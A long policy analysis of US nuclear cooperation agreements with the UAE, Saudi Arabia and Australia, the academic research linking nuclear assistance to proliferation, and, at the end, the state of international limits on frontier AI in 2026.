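The ban makes cheating easier to recognise. Any centrifuge plant in the UAE would breach the agreement, even one meant only to make reactor fuel, whereas in a country that may enrich uranium, inspectors who find centrifuges must establish whether the government declared them and what they are for. An American official told Congress in 2009 that the UAE had made a "principled decision", in testimony reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament organisation. Arms Control Today reported at the time that supporters saw the pact as a model for the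 whole Middle East, while critics thought it too weak.

The UAE also got some protection against a neighbour getting better terms. In a minute attached to the agreement, the United States confirmed that Emirati terms would be "no less favorable in scope and effect than those which may be accorded" to other countries in the region (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2020). The negotiators modelled this on the 1981 American agreement with Egypt. If a neighbour does get better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement to match. The United States has to hold those talks but does not have to agree to an amendment. The clause covers only American agreements, so a Russian sale of enrichment technology to a neighbour would not trigger it.

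The UAE's 2009 agreement puts the precedent effect in writing, while in most deals it is a matter of diplomatic argument. Since then, any American concession on enrichment to another Middle Eastern country has carried the risk of a second concession to the UAE, which gave American negotiators a reason to resist such concessions throughout the region.

*Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026) counts 26 American nuclear agreements in force, of which only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the gold standard. The Additional Protocol is far more widely accepted, and only two American partners lack it. One reason may be that the protocol requires a country to show inspectors more, whereas the gold standard's ban on enrichment requires it to give up a right that Article IV of the NPT affirms. Saudi Arabia seems to regard the Emirati terms as a voluntary exception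 that must not become the regional rule, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank. The UAE also describes its commitment as voluntary, saying on its embassy's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* page that it has "voluntarily committed to the highest standards".

The UAE now has four large reactors at Barakah, which supply about a quarter of its electricity, and no enrichment plant. The United States obtained the non-proliferation promise, but South Korea built the reactors and received most of the construction money.

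### The Saudi route to enrichment

Talks with Saudi Arabia repeatedly stalled for more than a decade because the kingdom would neither adopt the Additional Protocol nor give up enrichment. In *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn't dead*, Squassoni (2026) recounts that the Biden administration tried to get round this by offering a deal that included some form of enrichment and depended on Saudi recognition of Israel, but the October 2023 attack on Israel suspended the talks. The Trump administration then dropped the requirements to adopt the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), its secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had earlier co-written a Senate bill that would have made both compulsory for the Saudis.

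Trump approved the text on 16 July 2026, and the two energy ministers finished signing it on 22 July. It went to Congress on 24 August and became House Document 119-191. The agreement runs for thirty years and authorises sales of reactors, equipment and low-enriched uranium, with the usual American conditions on military use and reprocessing.

The passage on enrichment is the unusual part. All American agreements give Washington a say over enrichment of the material they cover, but Menton notes that they seldom set out how permission might come about. The Saudi text lays down a sequence:

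1. When the agreement takes effect, the two governments begin a two-year "Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study". It covers the commercial case for enrichment in both countries and the technologies that the United States could develop at home and deploy in the kingdom.
2. They then consult on transferring sensitive technology and on the approvals each would need at home.
3. Enrichment can begin only "if the parties agree in writing", with a ceiling of 5% uranium-235.
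4. A further study, on fuel for advanced reactors, could raise the ceiling to 20%.

These enrichment ceilings are less reassuring than they look, because most of the work comes at the start, when centrifuges have to remove a great mass of uranium-238. Enriching uranium to 5% takes more than three-quarters of the work needed to reach weapons-grade 90%, and enriching it to 20% takes about nine-tenths. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set the limit at 3.67%.

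Trump nevertheless wrote that there would be "no enrichment of material", and Energy Secretary Chris Wright said there was no near-term reason for it in a country without reactors. Neither statement directly contradicts the agreement, which does not oblige the United States to supply anything. Squassoni doubts that this settles the matter, because the two governments negotiated special safeguards for sensitive fuel plants, which they would have had little need for if they expected never to build one.

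American law is also an obstacle. Squassoni notes that supplying enrichment equipment would trigger penalties under the Arms Export Control Act unless the plant had multilateral management. A plant run by two governments would be hard to describe as multilateral. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology through its civil programme to a country without nuclear weapons.

Officials have reportedly discussed a "black box" enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, which Americans would build and operate without letting Saudi staff see the machinery. The European company URENCO runs similar plants whose operators do not know the centrifuge design, but its customers already had their own centrifuge knowledge. Saudi Arabia could also seize the plant, and a few hundred of its centrifuges would provide substantial enrichment capacity. The American centrifuge now in operation does about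 350 separative work units a year, compared with 8 to 10 for the Iranian machines that worry Washington most.

The American veto applies only to uranium that the United States supplies or that passes through American equipment. Saudi Arabia could enrich its own uranium in its own plant without breaching this part of the agreement, if it accepted ordinary IAEA safeguards. Two classified side letters may close some of this gap. The Wall Street Journal has reported that if the study comes out against enrichment, the kingdom must wait ten years before pursuing it alone or with another partner. The UAE's ban on enrichment is public and lasts as long as its agreement.

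### Inspectors at "covered sites"

In place of the Additional Protocol, the United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated a bilateral safeguards arrangement that the IAEA would carry out. The IAEA's board has to approve it before any joint nuclear work starts. Much of it closely follows the model protocol, including the 24 hours' notice for an inspection, the 180-day deadline for the first declaration and the ten-year plan for fuel activities. But these provisions apply only to "covered sites", the places where Saudi Arabia works with the United States under the agreement.

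| | Additional Protocol | Saudi bilateral arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice access | Nuclear sites throughout the country | Covered sites |
| Uranium mines and mills | The government reports them and inspectors can visit | Apparently outside, if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Fuel research that uses no nuclear material | The government reports it throughout the country | The government reports it at covered sites |
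| A question about an undeclared place | Inspectors can ask to go there | The two governments consult the IAEA |

Suppose Saudi engineers assembled centrifuges in a warehouse that had no connection with the American project and held no uranium. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA could ask to see the warehouse and take samples. Under the bilateral arrangement, it could inspect covered sites and, if its question remained open, begin consultations. The protocol was designed to close this gap after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. The State Department's assessment of the Saudi deal mentions reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah, on which the Saudi government declined to comment.

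Even without the Additional Protocol, the IAEA could request a special inspection of an undeclared location under its ordinary safeguards agreement, but it has hardly ever used this power. When it demanded a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Additional Protocol makes such visits routine, so a request is less of an accusation.

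Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has welcomed the Saudi arrangement as "added layers of very stringent verification", which is a fair description of the sites it covers. Defenders of engagement can also point to the end of an older Saudi exemption. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the kingdom's comprehensive safeguards agreement to 2009, but for years a "small quantities protocol", which the IAEA offers to countries with very little nuclear material, suspended most inspections. Saudi Arabia kept the protocol while an Argentine company was building it a research reactor, despite repeated IAEA requests to give it up. It did so in 2024, the Congressional Research Service notes. This was a real gain for common safeguards, but the American agreement deserves little of the credit, because it came two years later and the IAEA had been seeking the change independently.

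### Influence or precedent

The main argument for the Saudi deal is that if the United States had refused, another country would have supplied the kingdom's nuclear programme. Companies from Russia, China, France and South Korea have competed to build its first two large reactors, and a Chinese company has helped it look for uranium. Other suppliers have usually demanded less than the United States. If Saudi Arabia had bought Russian reactors, it would probably have had only ordinary safeguards. By that comparison, the bilateral deal adds some controls.

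David Albright, a physicist who studies weapons programmes, thinks American nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia might be better than a Saudi programme with a partner such as Pakistan, according to *Trump Risks Aiding and Abetting a Nuclear Arms Race* by JINSA, a Washington institute that focuses on American and Israeli security. JINSA accepts that American leverage over Saudi enrichment "may be the least bad outcome", but fears that Albright is too optimistic.

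The argument that Russia or China would supply Saudi Arabia if the United States refused is stronger for reactors than for enrichment. *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that wants Congress to oppose the deal, finds no public evidence that either country ever offered the kingdom enrichment. Russia's state company also has a commercial reason not to offer it, because it likes to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel, and a customer that enriches its own uranium has less need to buy that fuel. The United States may therefore have made its largest concession to match an offer that nobody else had made. Side letters or private conversations could show otherwise, but outsiders cannot check them.

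The administration also expects the agreement to bring in business. Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers" on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. These are mostly firms that American regulators have licensed or that the Energy Department funds, although the two governments can add others by written agreement. Squassoni estimates that a handful of reactors would be worth $40 to $60 billion, but doubts that Washington could hold the kingdom to a promise to buy them. American companies have been waiting to build reactors in India since 2008. Enrichment would give Saudi Arabia a stronger reason to buy American reactors than friendship would, which may be why the deal covers both enrichment and reactor sales.

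Critics worry most about what other exporters will do. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 criteria for selling enrichment technology, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, let a buyer without the Additional Protocol rely for the time being on "appropriate safeguards agreements" with the IAEA. That alternative suits Argentina and Brazil, but the United States could argue that its Saudi arrangement also counts as "appropriate". If so, any exporter could write a private inspection scheme for a favoured customer and claim to follow the guidelines. The State Department's public assessment does not discuss this problem.

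So far this is a risk rather than a breach, because the United States has transferred no enrichment technology and may never do so. But the 2011 rule was the one clear improvement in common controls after the Indian exemption, and China and Russia would find it easier to ignore if the United States, its main sponsor, made an exception.

The deal may also make it harder to get Iran to accept nuclear limits. Iranian negotiators have long refused limits that other countries without nuclear weapons do not face. The United States wants Iran to accept the Additional Protocol and suspend enrichment for fifteen to twenty years, while it lets Saudi Arabia, Iran's chief rival, go without the Protocol and study enrichment. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would "follow suit as soon as possible". Iran has attacked much of the region during the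 2026 war, and the Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation* warns that many of the governments it hit will probably want a deterrent of their own.

### The Saudi deal in Congress

The agreement meets the nine conditions of American law, so it did not need a vote of approval in Congress, and opponents had to pass a resolution of disapproval to stop it. The president can veto such a resolution, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. In November 2025 the administration had already sent Congress the report that the 2019 law requires for a country without the Additional Protocol.

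Some Republicans were uneasy. Davenport reports that John Barrasso of Wyoming said the deal could make it harder to get Iran to give up enrichment. House Democrats proposed a bill against the agreement in September, and on 15 October the Democratic senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution of disapproval. They called the pact "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" in the Middle East (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*).

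On 8 December 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 against taking up a resolution to block the US-Saudi nuclear agreement. Three Republicans, Rand Paul, John Kennedy and Susan Collins, sided with the Democrats (Al-Monitor, *Senate rejects bid to block US-Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). If one opponent had changed sides, the Senate would have debated the resolution, but the president would almost certainly have vetoed it if Congress had passed it. The agreement was not yet in force on the day of the vote, but the administration could bring it into force before the end of the month.

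Trump or Congress could still slow the Saudi agreement. Trump has said that approval depends on Saudi recognition of Israel. He sent the text to Congress without that condition, but White House officials insist it stands, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The Emirati agreement took effect only when the two governments exchanged notes, two months after the congressional review ended. If the Saudi agreement needs the same step, Trump could withhold the notes. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so the Congress that meets in January 2027 may try to attach conditions to individual exports. An earlier Congress attached such conditions to exports under the nuclear agreement with China.

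### Has anyone asked for the Saudi terms?

No Emirati request for matching terms had become public by early December 2026. Menton and the Arms Control Association both describe a request as possible, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* raises it as a question. The lack of a public request proves little, because the Emirati clause concerns terms that the United States has granted to a neighbour, and the Saudi agreement had not yet taken effect.

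Once it does, the UAE will have a good case. It has four working reactors that need fuel, while Saudi Arabia has none, so a study of enrichment would make more commercial sense in Abu Dhabi than in Riyadh. The UAE can also ask for the details of Saudi Arabia's better terms, though it is unclear how much of the classified side letters Washington would show it. But the UAE has gained considerable standing from its restraint and may prefer not to press the claim yet. Critics say Turkey and Egypt might also want similar treatment, but neither is known to have asked for it because of the Saudi deal.

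In November 2025 Trump reversed the long-standing American opposition to South Korean enrichment, and the two governments are now negotiating its scope. The Saudi agreement cannot have caused this reversal, because it was signed eight months later. South Korea's route to enrichment also includes no American technology and comes from an older agreement, which allows enrichment below 20% if a joint commission consents. The South Korean and Saudi cases seem more likely to result from the same change of policy in Washington than from one setting a precedent for the other.

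### Submarine fuel outside safeguards

Australia's deal raises a different problem, that of nuclear material that legally leaves inspection. In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a defence partnership whose main project is to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Australia plans to buy at least three American Virginia-class boats from the early 2030s and then build a new class designed with Britain. American and British naval reactors use uranium enriched above 90%. By outside estimates, each core holds hundreds of kilograms of it, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb.

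The NPT does not forbid this, because a submarine reactor is neither a nuclear explosive nor a peaceful activity. When IAEA members drew up the standard safeguards agreement in the early 1970s, some wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships, so the drafters included a procedure for them, which is Article 14 in Australia's agreement.

The procedure begins when a government tells the IAEA what it plans to do with the material. The government must confirm that it has not promised to keep the material for peaceful use and that it will not make weapons with it. The government and the agency then agree on when safeguards stop and what the government will report, including the total quantity and composition of the material. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency's consent covers only timing, procedures and reporting, so it does not approve the submarines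 themselves and has no right to military secrets.

No country has completed this procedure. Canada came closest when it announced plans for a fleet of nuclear submarines in 1987, but it cancelled them two years later.

Few critics suspect Australia of wanting a bomb, but they worry that another government could later announce a submarine programme, withdraw enriched uranium from inspection and use the secrecy to build a weapon. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it had decided to develop naval propulsion at some point. Under ordinary safeguards, inspectors who cannot account for a bomb's worth of uranium have grounds to raise the alarm. With naval fuel, they might have to rely on a government's word for decades, because a Virginia-class reactor runs for about 33 years without refuelling.

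In March 2023, Australia asked the IAEA to begin negotiating an Article 14 arrangement, and it offered conditions that the article does not require. Its partners will deliver the reactors as complete, welded units. Australia will not refuel them, and it has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make nuclear fuel for this programme. To get at the uranium, it would have to cut open a submarine's reactor and treat the fuel chemically in a plant that it does not have. Inspectors could look for such a plant elsewhere under the Additional Protocol, which Australia was the first country to bring into force. It is technically hard to confirm that the fuel is still in the submarine without revealing the reactor's design. The negotiations were still under way in 2025.

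The usual terms of American nuclear agreements forbid any military use, so Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States needed a separate treaty on naval propulsion. It came into force in January 2025 and permits the transfer of reactors and their fuel to Australia.

China has fought the plan at the IAEA since 2021. It argues that the transfer of weapons-grade uranium by two nuclear powers breaks the NPT, and that all the agency's members should settle the terms together. The AUKUS governments answer that Article 14 leaves the arrangement to Australia and the agency. Grossi has said that he will take the result to the agency's 35-member board. AUKUS has the stronger legal argument, since the treaty does not ban military propulsion and the drafters of the safeguards agreement provided for it. China has a better point about procedure, because the first arrangement will guide later ones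 and other members have an interest in what it contains.

### Brazil and South Korea

When the three governments announced AUKUS, a senior American official told reporters that the United States regarded the transfer as a "one-off", a position it held for about four years.

Brazil's plans for a nuclear submarine predate AUKUS. Its navy began work on the technology in the late 1970s, and France has been helping to build the non-nuclear parts of the boat since a 2008 agreement. But Brazil opened formal discussions with the IAEA on safeguards for the submarine's fuel in December 2021, three months after the AUKUS announcement. Its request rests on a provision in its joint safeguards agreement with Argentina that mentions submarines and calls for "special procedures" while the fuel is in use. AUKUS probably affected the timing and gave Brazil a useful comparison, but Brazil already had its claim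 under that agreement.

Brazil's fuel would be less dangerous than Australia's in one way, since Brazil intends to stay below 20% enrichment, but it would be harder to inspect. Brazil enriches its own uranium, makes its own fuel and has not signed the Additional Protocol, so it cannot offer most of the assurances that Australia can. Inspectors would have to follow material through a chain of Brazilian plants before it reached the submarine.

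South Korea is more clearly following Australia's example. Its governments have wanted nuclear submarines since the early 2000s, and in 2020 the United States reportedly turned down a request for fuel. In October 2025 President Lee Jae-myung publicly asked Trump for fuel, and Trump approved a submarine the next day. In a joint statement in November, the United States repeated its approval and the two countries promised to look for ways to supply the fuel. South Korea needs its own exception from the ban on military use, and its officials have pointed to Australia's as a model.

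North Korea's submarine programme explains much of South Korea's demand, and Seoul would have asked again whatever Australia had done. But the American answer changed, partly because of AUKUS. After 2021 the United States could no longer say that it did not share naval reactor fuel with allies that had no nuclear weapons. Trump was also willing to trade such permissions for investment and shipbuilding.

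South Korea could copy the sealed reactors and reporting rules from Australia's arrangement, but not the promise to stay out of enrichment, because it is negotiating with Washington for permission to enrich. If it won that permission, it could have both a civil enrichment plant and a stock of naval fuel outside normal inspection, a combination that Australia's conditions prevent. The IAEA would then have to devise much stricter checks for South Korea than for Australia, and Seoul could object that it was being treated worse than an ally with the same kind of submarine.

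## What statistical studies of nuclear cooperation find

The nuclear deals with India, Saudi Arabia and Australia are well known because they were controversial, so they may not be typical. Governments signed more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements between 1950 and 2000, and few attracted much notice. Several political scientists have compiled datasets of such agreements, or of the technology and reactors that countries obtained, and looked for a link with weapons programmes. Their results seem to conflict, largely because they define nuclear assistance differently.

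The main datasets record what happened in the country that received help, so they can test the older worry that peaceful cooperation helps the recipient move towards a bomb. They can't show whether a deal made other governments less willing to keep a common rule, and they stop around 2000, eight years before the exemption for India.

### Ordinary cooperation

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed the 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements and found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann argued that people trained for a civil programme know much of what a military one needs, which makes a bomb easier to attempt and more tempting to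 a government that feels threatened by a neighbour. He also traced the Indian and Pakistani programmes. The obvious example is India's 1974 explosion, which used plutonium from a Canadian reactor.

Such a correlation has a serious weakness, which statisticians call selection. Suppose the generals of Norvia, the imaginary country from earlier, already want a bomb, so they sign agreements that train physicists. A few years later, Norvia starts a weapons programme. The data will show cooperation followed by a weapons programme, although the generals' ambition caused both.

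Suppliers also choose their partners. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that they do so for strategic reasons and that non-proliferation norms explain very little. A country with a dangerous enemy may attract help from that enemy's other rivals, and the same enemy gives it a reason to want a bomb, which would make cooperation look more dangerous than it is. Suppliers may also turn away the buyers they trust least, which would have the opposite effect, so the direction of the error isn't obvious in advance.

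Researchers can control for measurable factors such as wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries. They can also check whether nuclear help came before a weapons effort, though case histories do this better than statistics. They cannot control directly for how much each government secretly wanted a bomb, because nobody has a yearly measure of it.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann's article in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal, and he answered them in the same issue. Matthew Kroenig, one of the four critics, had already built a dataset that leaves out most of what Fuhrmann counts.

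### Help with the dangerous parts

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied only "sensitive" assistance, which he defined as help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He excluded research reactors, power reactors and scientific exchanges. He found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000, from China in 1958 to Libya and North Korea in 1997. Three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had nuclear weapons by 2000, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

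Kroenig then estimated, for 156 countries, how the risk of acquiring a bomb in a given year changed once a country had received such help. With wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances held constant, the risk rose by 711%, or about eightfold. Having a substantial industrial base multiplied the risk by about thirty.

He dealt with selection in two ways. First, he looked only at the 18 countries that had a weapons programme at some point, all of which presumably wanted a bomb. Among them, sensitive help still raised the risk by 338%. Second, he used matching, which pairs each observation of a recipient with the most similar observation of a country that got no such help. Before matching, about three-quarters of the observations for recipients showed substantial industry, against 23% for the rest, and the gap for long-running rivalries was nearly as wide. After matching, the two groups were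 almost the same on both counts, and the estimated increase in risk went up to more than 1,200%.

Matching makes it hard to attribute the result to industry or rivalries, but it doesn't account for motives, because it works only on measured traits. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* finds that a supplier's strategic position best explains why it gives sensitive help, and that suppliers are readier to help a country that shares their enemy. France's choice of Israel, for example, was not random. The figures also rest on only three successes: China, Israel and Pakistan. Removing any one of them did not change the finding, but percentages based on so few cases are much less precise than they look. Coding the cases also requires judgement. Kroenig's text presents Egypt as a country that suppliers repeatedly turned away, but his list of recipients includes it for French help with reprocessing in 1980.

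Even so, the finding is plausible without the statistics, because enrichment and reprocessing are the hardest steps in building a bomb, and a supplier who provides them saves the recipient years of trial and error. It is more relevant to the Saudi agreement, which opens a possible route to enrichment, than to the Emirati one, which rules enrichment out.

Giving nuclear aid through a multilateral agency does not seem to remove the danger. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found that countries receiving IAEA technical aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. Selection could bias this result too, because governments choose which projects to request, and those already interested in weapons may request fuel-cycle aid. But if the link is real, the type of aid matters at least as much as whether it comes from one government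 or from an agency with common rules.

### Power stations as a restraint

Power reactors, which generate electricity, are the largest thing most nuclear deals provide. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) tries to isolate their effect by comparing countries that had a power reactor, working or under construction, with countries that had none. Most of its tests cover the years from 1954, when the first power reactor joined a grid, to 2000.

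| | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only working reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, counting reactors under construction as well | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| American assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
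| Years of pursuing a bomb in which the country faced American sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The second row's apparent support for Fuhrmann rests on only about four weapons programmes begun in 780 country-years (one country observed for one year). Miller notes that one of them, Iran's, started while work on the country's only power reactor had stopped because of the war with Iraq. To reduce the risk of confusing cause and effect, he tested whether having reactors in one year was associated with starting a weapons programme in the next. He then ran nine models with different measures and controls. An energy programme was associated with lower odds of seeking a bomb in seven of them, but the effect was not distinguishable from zero at the usual 95% standard in any of the nine.

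Twenty-eight countries had energy programmes and never pursued weapons. Only Argentina had a working power reactor before it started a weapons programme, and historians dispute whether it ever wanted the bomb. Miller's tests are evidence against a large effect, though he concedes that with so few events they could miss a modest one.

Miller and Fuhrmann can both be right, partly because they classify the same countries differently. By Miller's count, 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. They include Luxembourg and Uruguay, but also Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which are five of the seven countries that sought weapons without an energy programme. Fuhrmann counts these five as recipients of cooperation, while Miller counts them as countries without nuclear energy. Small research and training programmes may well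 be more dangerous than large ones that supply electricity.

Miller's explanation is that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder. Inspectors and spies can watch the programme, as the intelligence figures suggest, though they also show that American analysts tended to exaggerate what such countries were doing. Suppliers can also cut off what the programme needs. In 1977 most officials at a Taiwanese government meeting said that they had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon supply half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden built its civil programme partly to provide plutonium for weapons, then found that the programme depended on American heavy water and fuel.

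Selection could still explain some of this. If the United States had kept reactors away from the most dangerous countries, the countries that got them would look peaceful. Miller found two serious attempts to do so, against Libya and Iran, and only the one against Libya succeeded. Countries that choose nuclear power might also be less interested in weapons for reasons missing from the datasets, and Miller accepts that he can't rule this out.

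France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons while running nuclear energy programmes. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it wanted their cooperation on other matters. This points to a problem with bilateral deals generally. Reactor sales give the seller leverage, but governments usually sell to countries they want to keep as friends, so they may be unwilling to use it.

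Miller nevertheless advised Washington in 2017 to stop demanding the "gold standard" that the UAE accepted. He thought the demand sent buyers to Russia and that quiet pressure could achieve the same result. The Saudi agreement follows the first half of that advice. Miller's evidence gives the agreement only limited support, because he found power reactors fairly safe but expected enrichment plants to draw much harsher scrutiny.

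### What the help bought

All these studies examine how assistance affected a country's chances of building a bomb. *Supply to Deny* (2020), by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, examines what recipient governments gave in return. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on the buyer joining non-proliferation agreements, above all the NPT. Gibbons concludes from case studies of governments deciding whether to join that offering technology was an effective way to persuade them. Joining also gives a country more to lose if it later tries to build a bomb.

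Suppose Norvia joins the NPT in order to buy a research reactor. An analyst who controls for treaty membership will compare Norvia only with other members, and so will miss the sale's main effect, which was to bring Norvia into the treaty. Miller left membership out of his main models for a different reason. He thought critics might see the treaty as cover for a weapons programme. When he added membership as a check, he found much the same result.

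Case studies have their own selection problem, because a country that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in exchange for a reactor may have had no interest in weapons anyway. Even so, joining brought in inspectors, which is useful if a later government does want weapons. Gibbons's argument also depends on suppliers attaching the same condition to their separate deals, and the exemption for India broke that pattern.

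### Verdier's mix of rules and private bargains

Verdier's (2008) *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* offers a general reason why one set of rules might need private deals alongside it. It assumes that countries want the bomb mainly because of a local rival. Each pair of rivals is in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather neither had the bomb than both did, but each is better off with one whatever the other does, so both build. The superpowers want to prevent this, and they can change the calculation with threats and bribes. Countries differ in how much they lose by giving up the bomb.

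In a hypothetical group of ten countries, seven would give up nuclear weapons for benefits worth 2, two would want 5, and one would want 20.

1. If every member must have identical terms, the superpowers have to offer 5 to attract the first nine, at a cost of 45.
2. If they offer everyone 2 and privately add 3 for each of the two reluctant countries, the same nine join for 24.
3. The tenth would cost another 20. If punishing it is cheaper, the superpowers leave it out and punish it.

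Verdier also divides countries into three groups. Those that lose little by joining accept the treaty's terms alone, those in the middle need a bilateral deal as well, and the most reluctant stay outside and face penalties. He therefore calls bilateralism an efficient part of a multilateral system rather than its opposite.

In the example, side deals strengthen the rule because they bring in countries that would otherwise refuse. The saving disappears if the seven easy countries learn of the extra payment and claim to be reluctant too, which is another form of the precedent effect. India is a hard case for the theory, which implies that the superpowers should have excluded it. For three decades they largely did, but in 2008 India got a private bargain without joining the treaty. The Saudi deal, by contrast, rewards a country that is already a member, which makes sense on Verdier's terms only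 if the kingdom might otherwise have dropped its commitments.

A bilateral deal can also conflict with multilateral rules. Chatham House's *As nuclear negotiations show, US bilateral deal-making is no substitute for multilateralism* (2025) warns that if Washington puts its talks with Iran ahead of NPT diplomacy, the two could produce conflicting obligations and endanger the treaty. Verdier's mix of bilateral and multilateral agreements assumes that the superpowers continue to support the common terms.

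### Collusion between the superpowers

Verdier assumes that the superpowers act together. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask when they would. Their model combines two common views of the NPT, as a grand bargain that countries join willingly and as a cartel that strong countries impose on weak ones. They assume that the spread of the bomb hurts both superpowers, partly because it disrupts their alliances, and that forcing a country to stop seeking the bomb takes substantial resources.

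The argument is that some countries will want a bomb whatever the treaty offers them, so somebody must coerce them. Neither superpower can do this well alone, since a country under pressure from one can look to the other for support. The superpowers therefore have to collude, each restraining the countries on its own side. They can do this for only a few countries, so the treaty must be attractive enough for the rest to comply by choice. The Soviet record fits this argument, since Moscow used fuel supplies and safeguards to control its clients' programmes and joined the London suppliers' talks in 1975. In a review published by H-Diplo, a scholarly network for diplomatic history, Coe criticised Miller's later book on American policy for neglecting the Soviet role.

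On this account, a side deal does little damage as long as it rewards a country for staying within the bargain. A deal that spares one power's friend from enforcement does more damage, because it gives the other power less reason to restrain its own friends. China's reactor sales to Pakistan may have been a response to such a deal.

The theory also suggests that special deals do more harm when the great powers are not cooperating. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, judges that cooperation among the United States, Russia and China against the spread of nuclear weapons has faltered in recent years. Eliza Gheorghe's work on competition among suppliers is consistent with this theory. According to a review on H-Diplo, she finds that countries seeking the bomb got foreign help more easily in the early Cold War than during détente or the years of American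 dominance, and that the risk from suppliers should be greatest in the period now beginning, when several powers are rivals. American leverage has also shrunk. Miller cites a 2017 count in which American companies had won export sales for only four of the sixty reactors then under construction worldwide.

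## The international limits on frontier AI in 2026

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the published rule that the Nuclear Suppliers Group waived for India. Since 2023, governments have produced summit declarations, a testing network, a UN panel, a European law and a human rights convention, and many exporting countries still share a control list that dates from the 1990s. A bilateral deal can weaken these measures only if they set limits that someone enforces.

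| Instrument | Who takes part | Legal force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | 28 countries at first, later more than 80 | None | Nobody |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Twenty companies | None | The companies themselves |
| Network of government AI institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | None | Members run joint tests but cannot demand access to a model |
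| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | All UN members | A resolution creates both bodies but limits no one's AI | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Companies that offer models in the EU | Binding law | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | Binding treaty | A conference of the member states reads their reports |
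| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996 | 42 exporting countries | Non-binding list, which members write into national law | Each government, for its own exports |

### Summit declarations and company promises

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 28 countries that signed its declaration, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to keep meeting. Six months later in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined afterwards. Each company promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and to stop developing or deploying a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

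These promises come closer to limiting the models themselves than any declaration does, and the signatories include American, Chinese and Emirati companies. But each company chooses its own level and can change it, and no government agreed to enforce the promises.

More countries have signed the AI summit declarations over time, but the texts have less content. The United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris in February 2025. A year later in New Delhi both signed, along with China, Russia, Iran and the EU. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted more than 80 signatory countries. The New Delhi text is non-binding and favours "industry-led voluntary measures", which suits the Trump administration. Many governments probably agreed to it because it commits them to little.

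The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, also runs a voluntary scheme under which companies report how they manage AI risks. Officials updated it in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from their June summit did not mention it, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

### The network of government institutes

After the Bletchley summit, several governments set up AI safety institutes to test models. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States formed an international network, chaired by the United States. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had already done.

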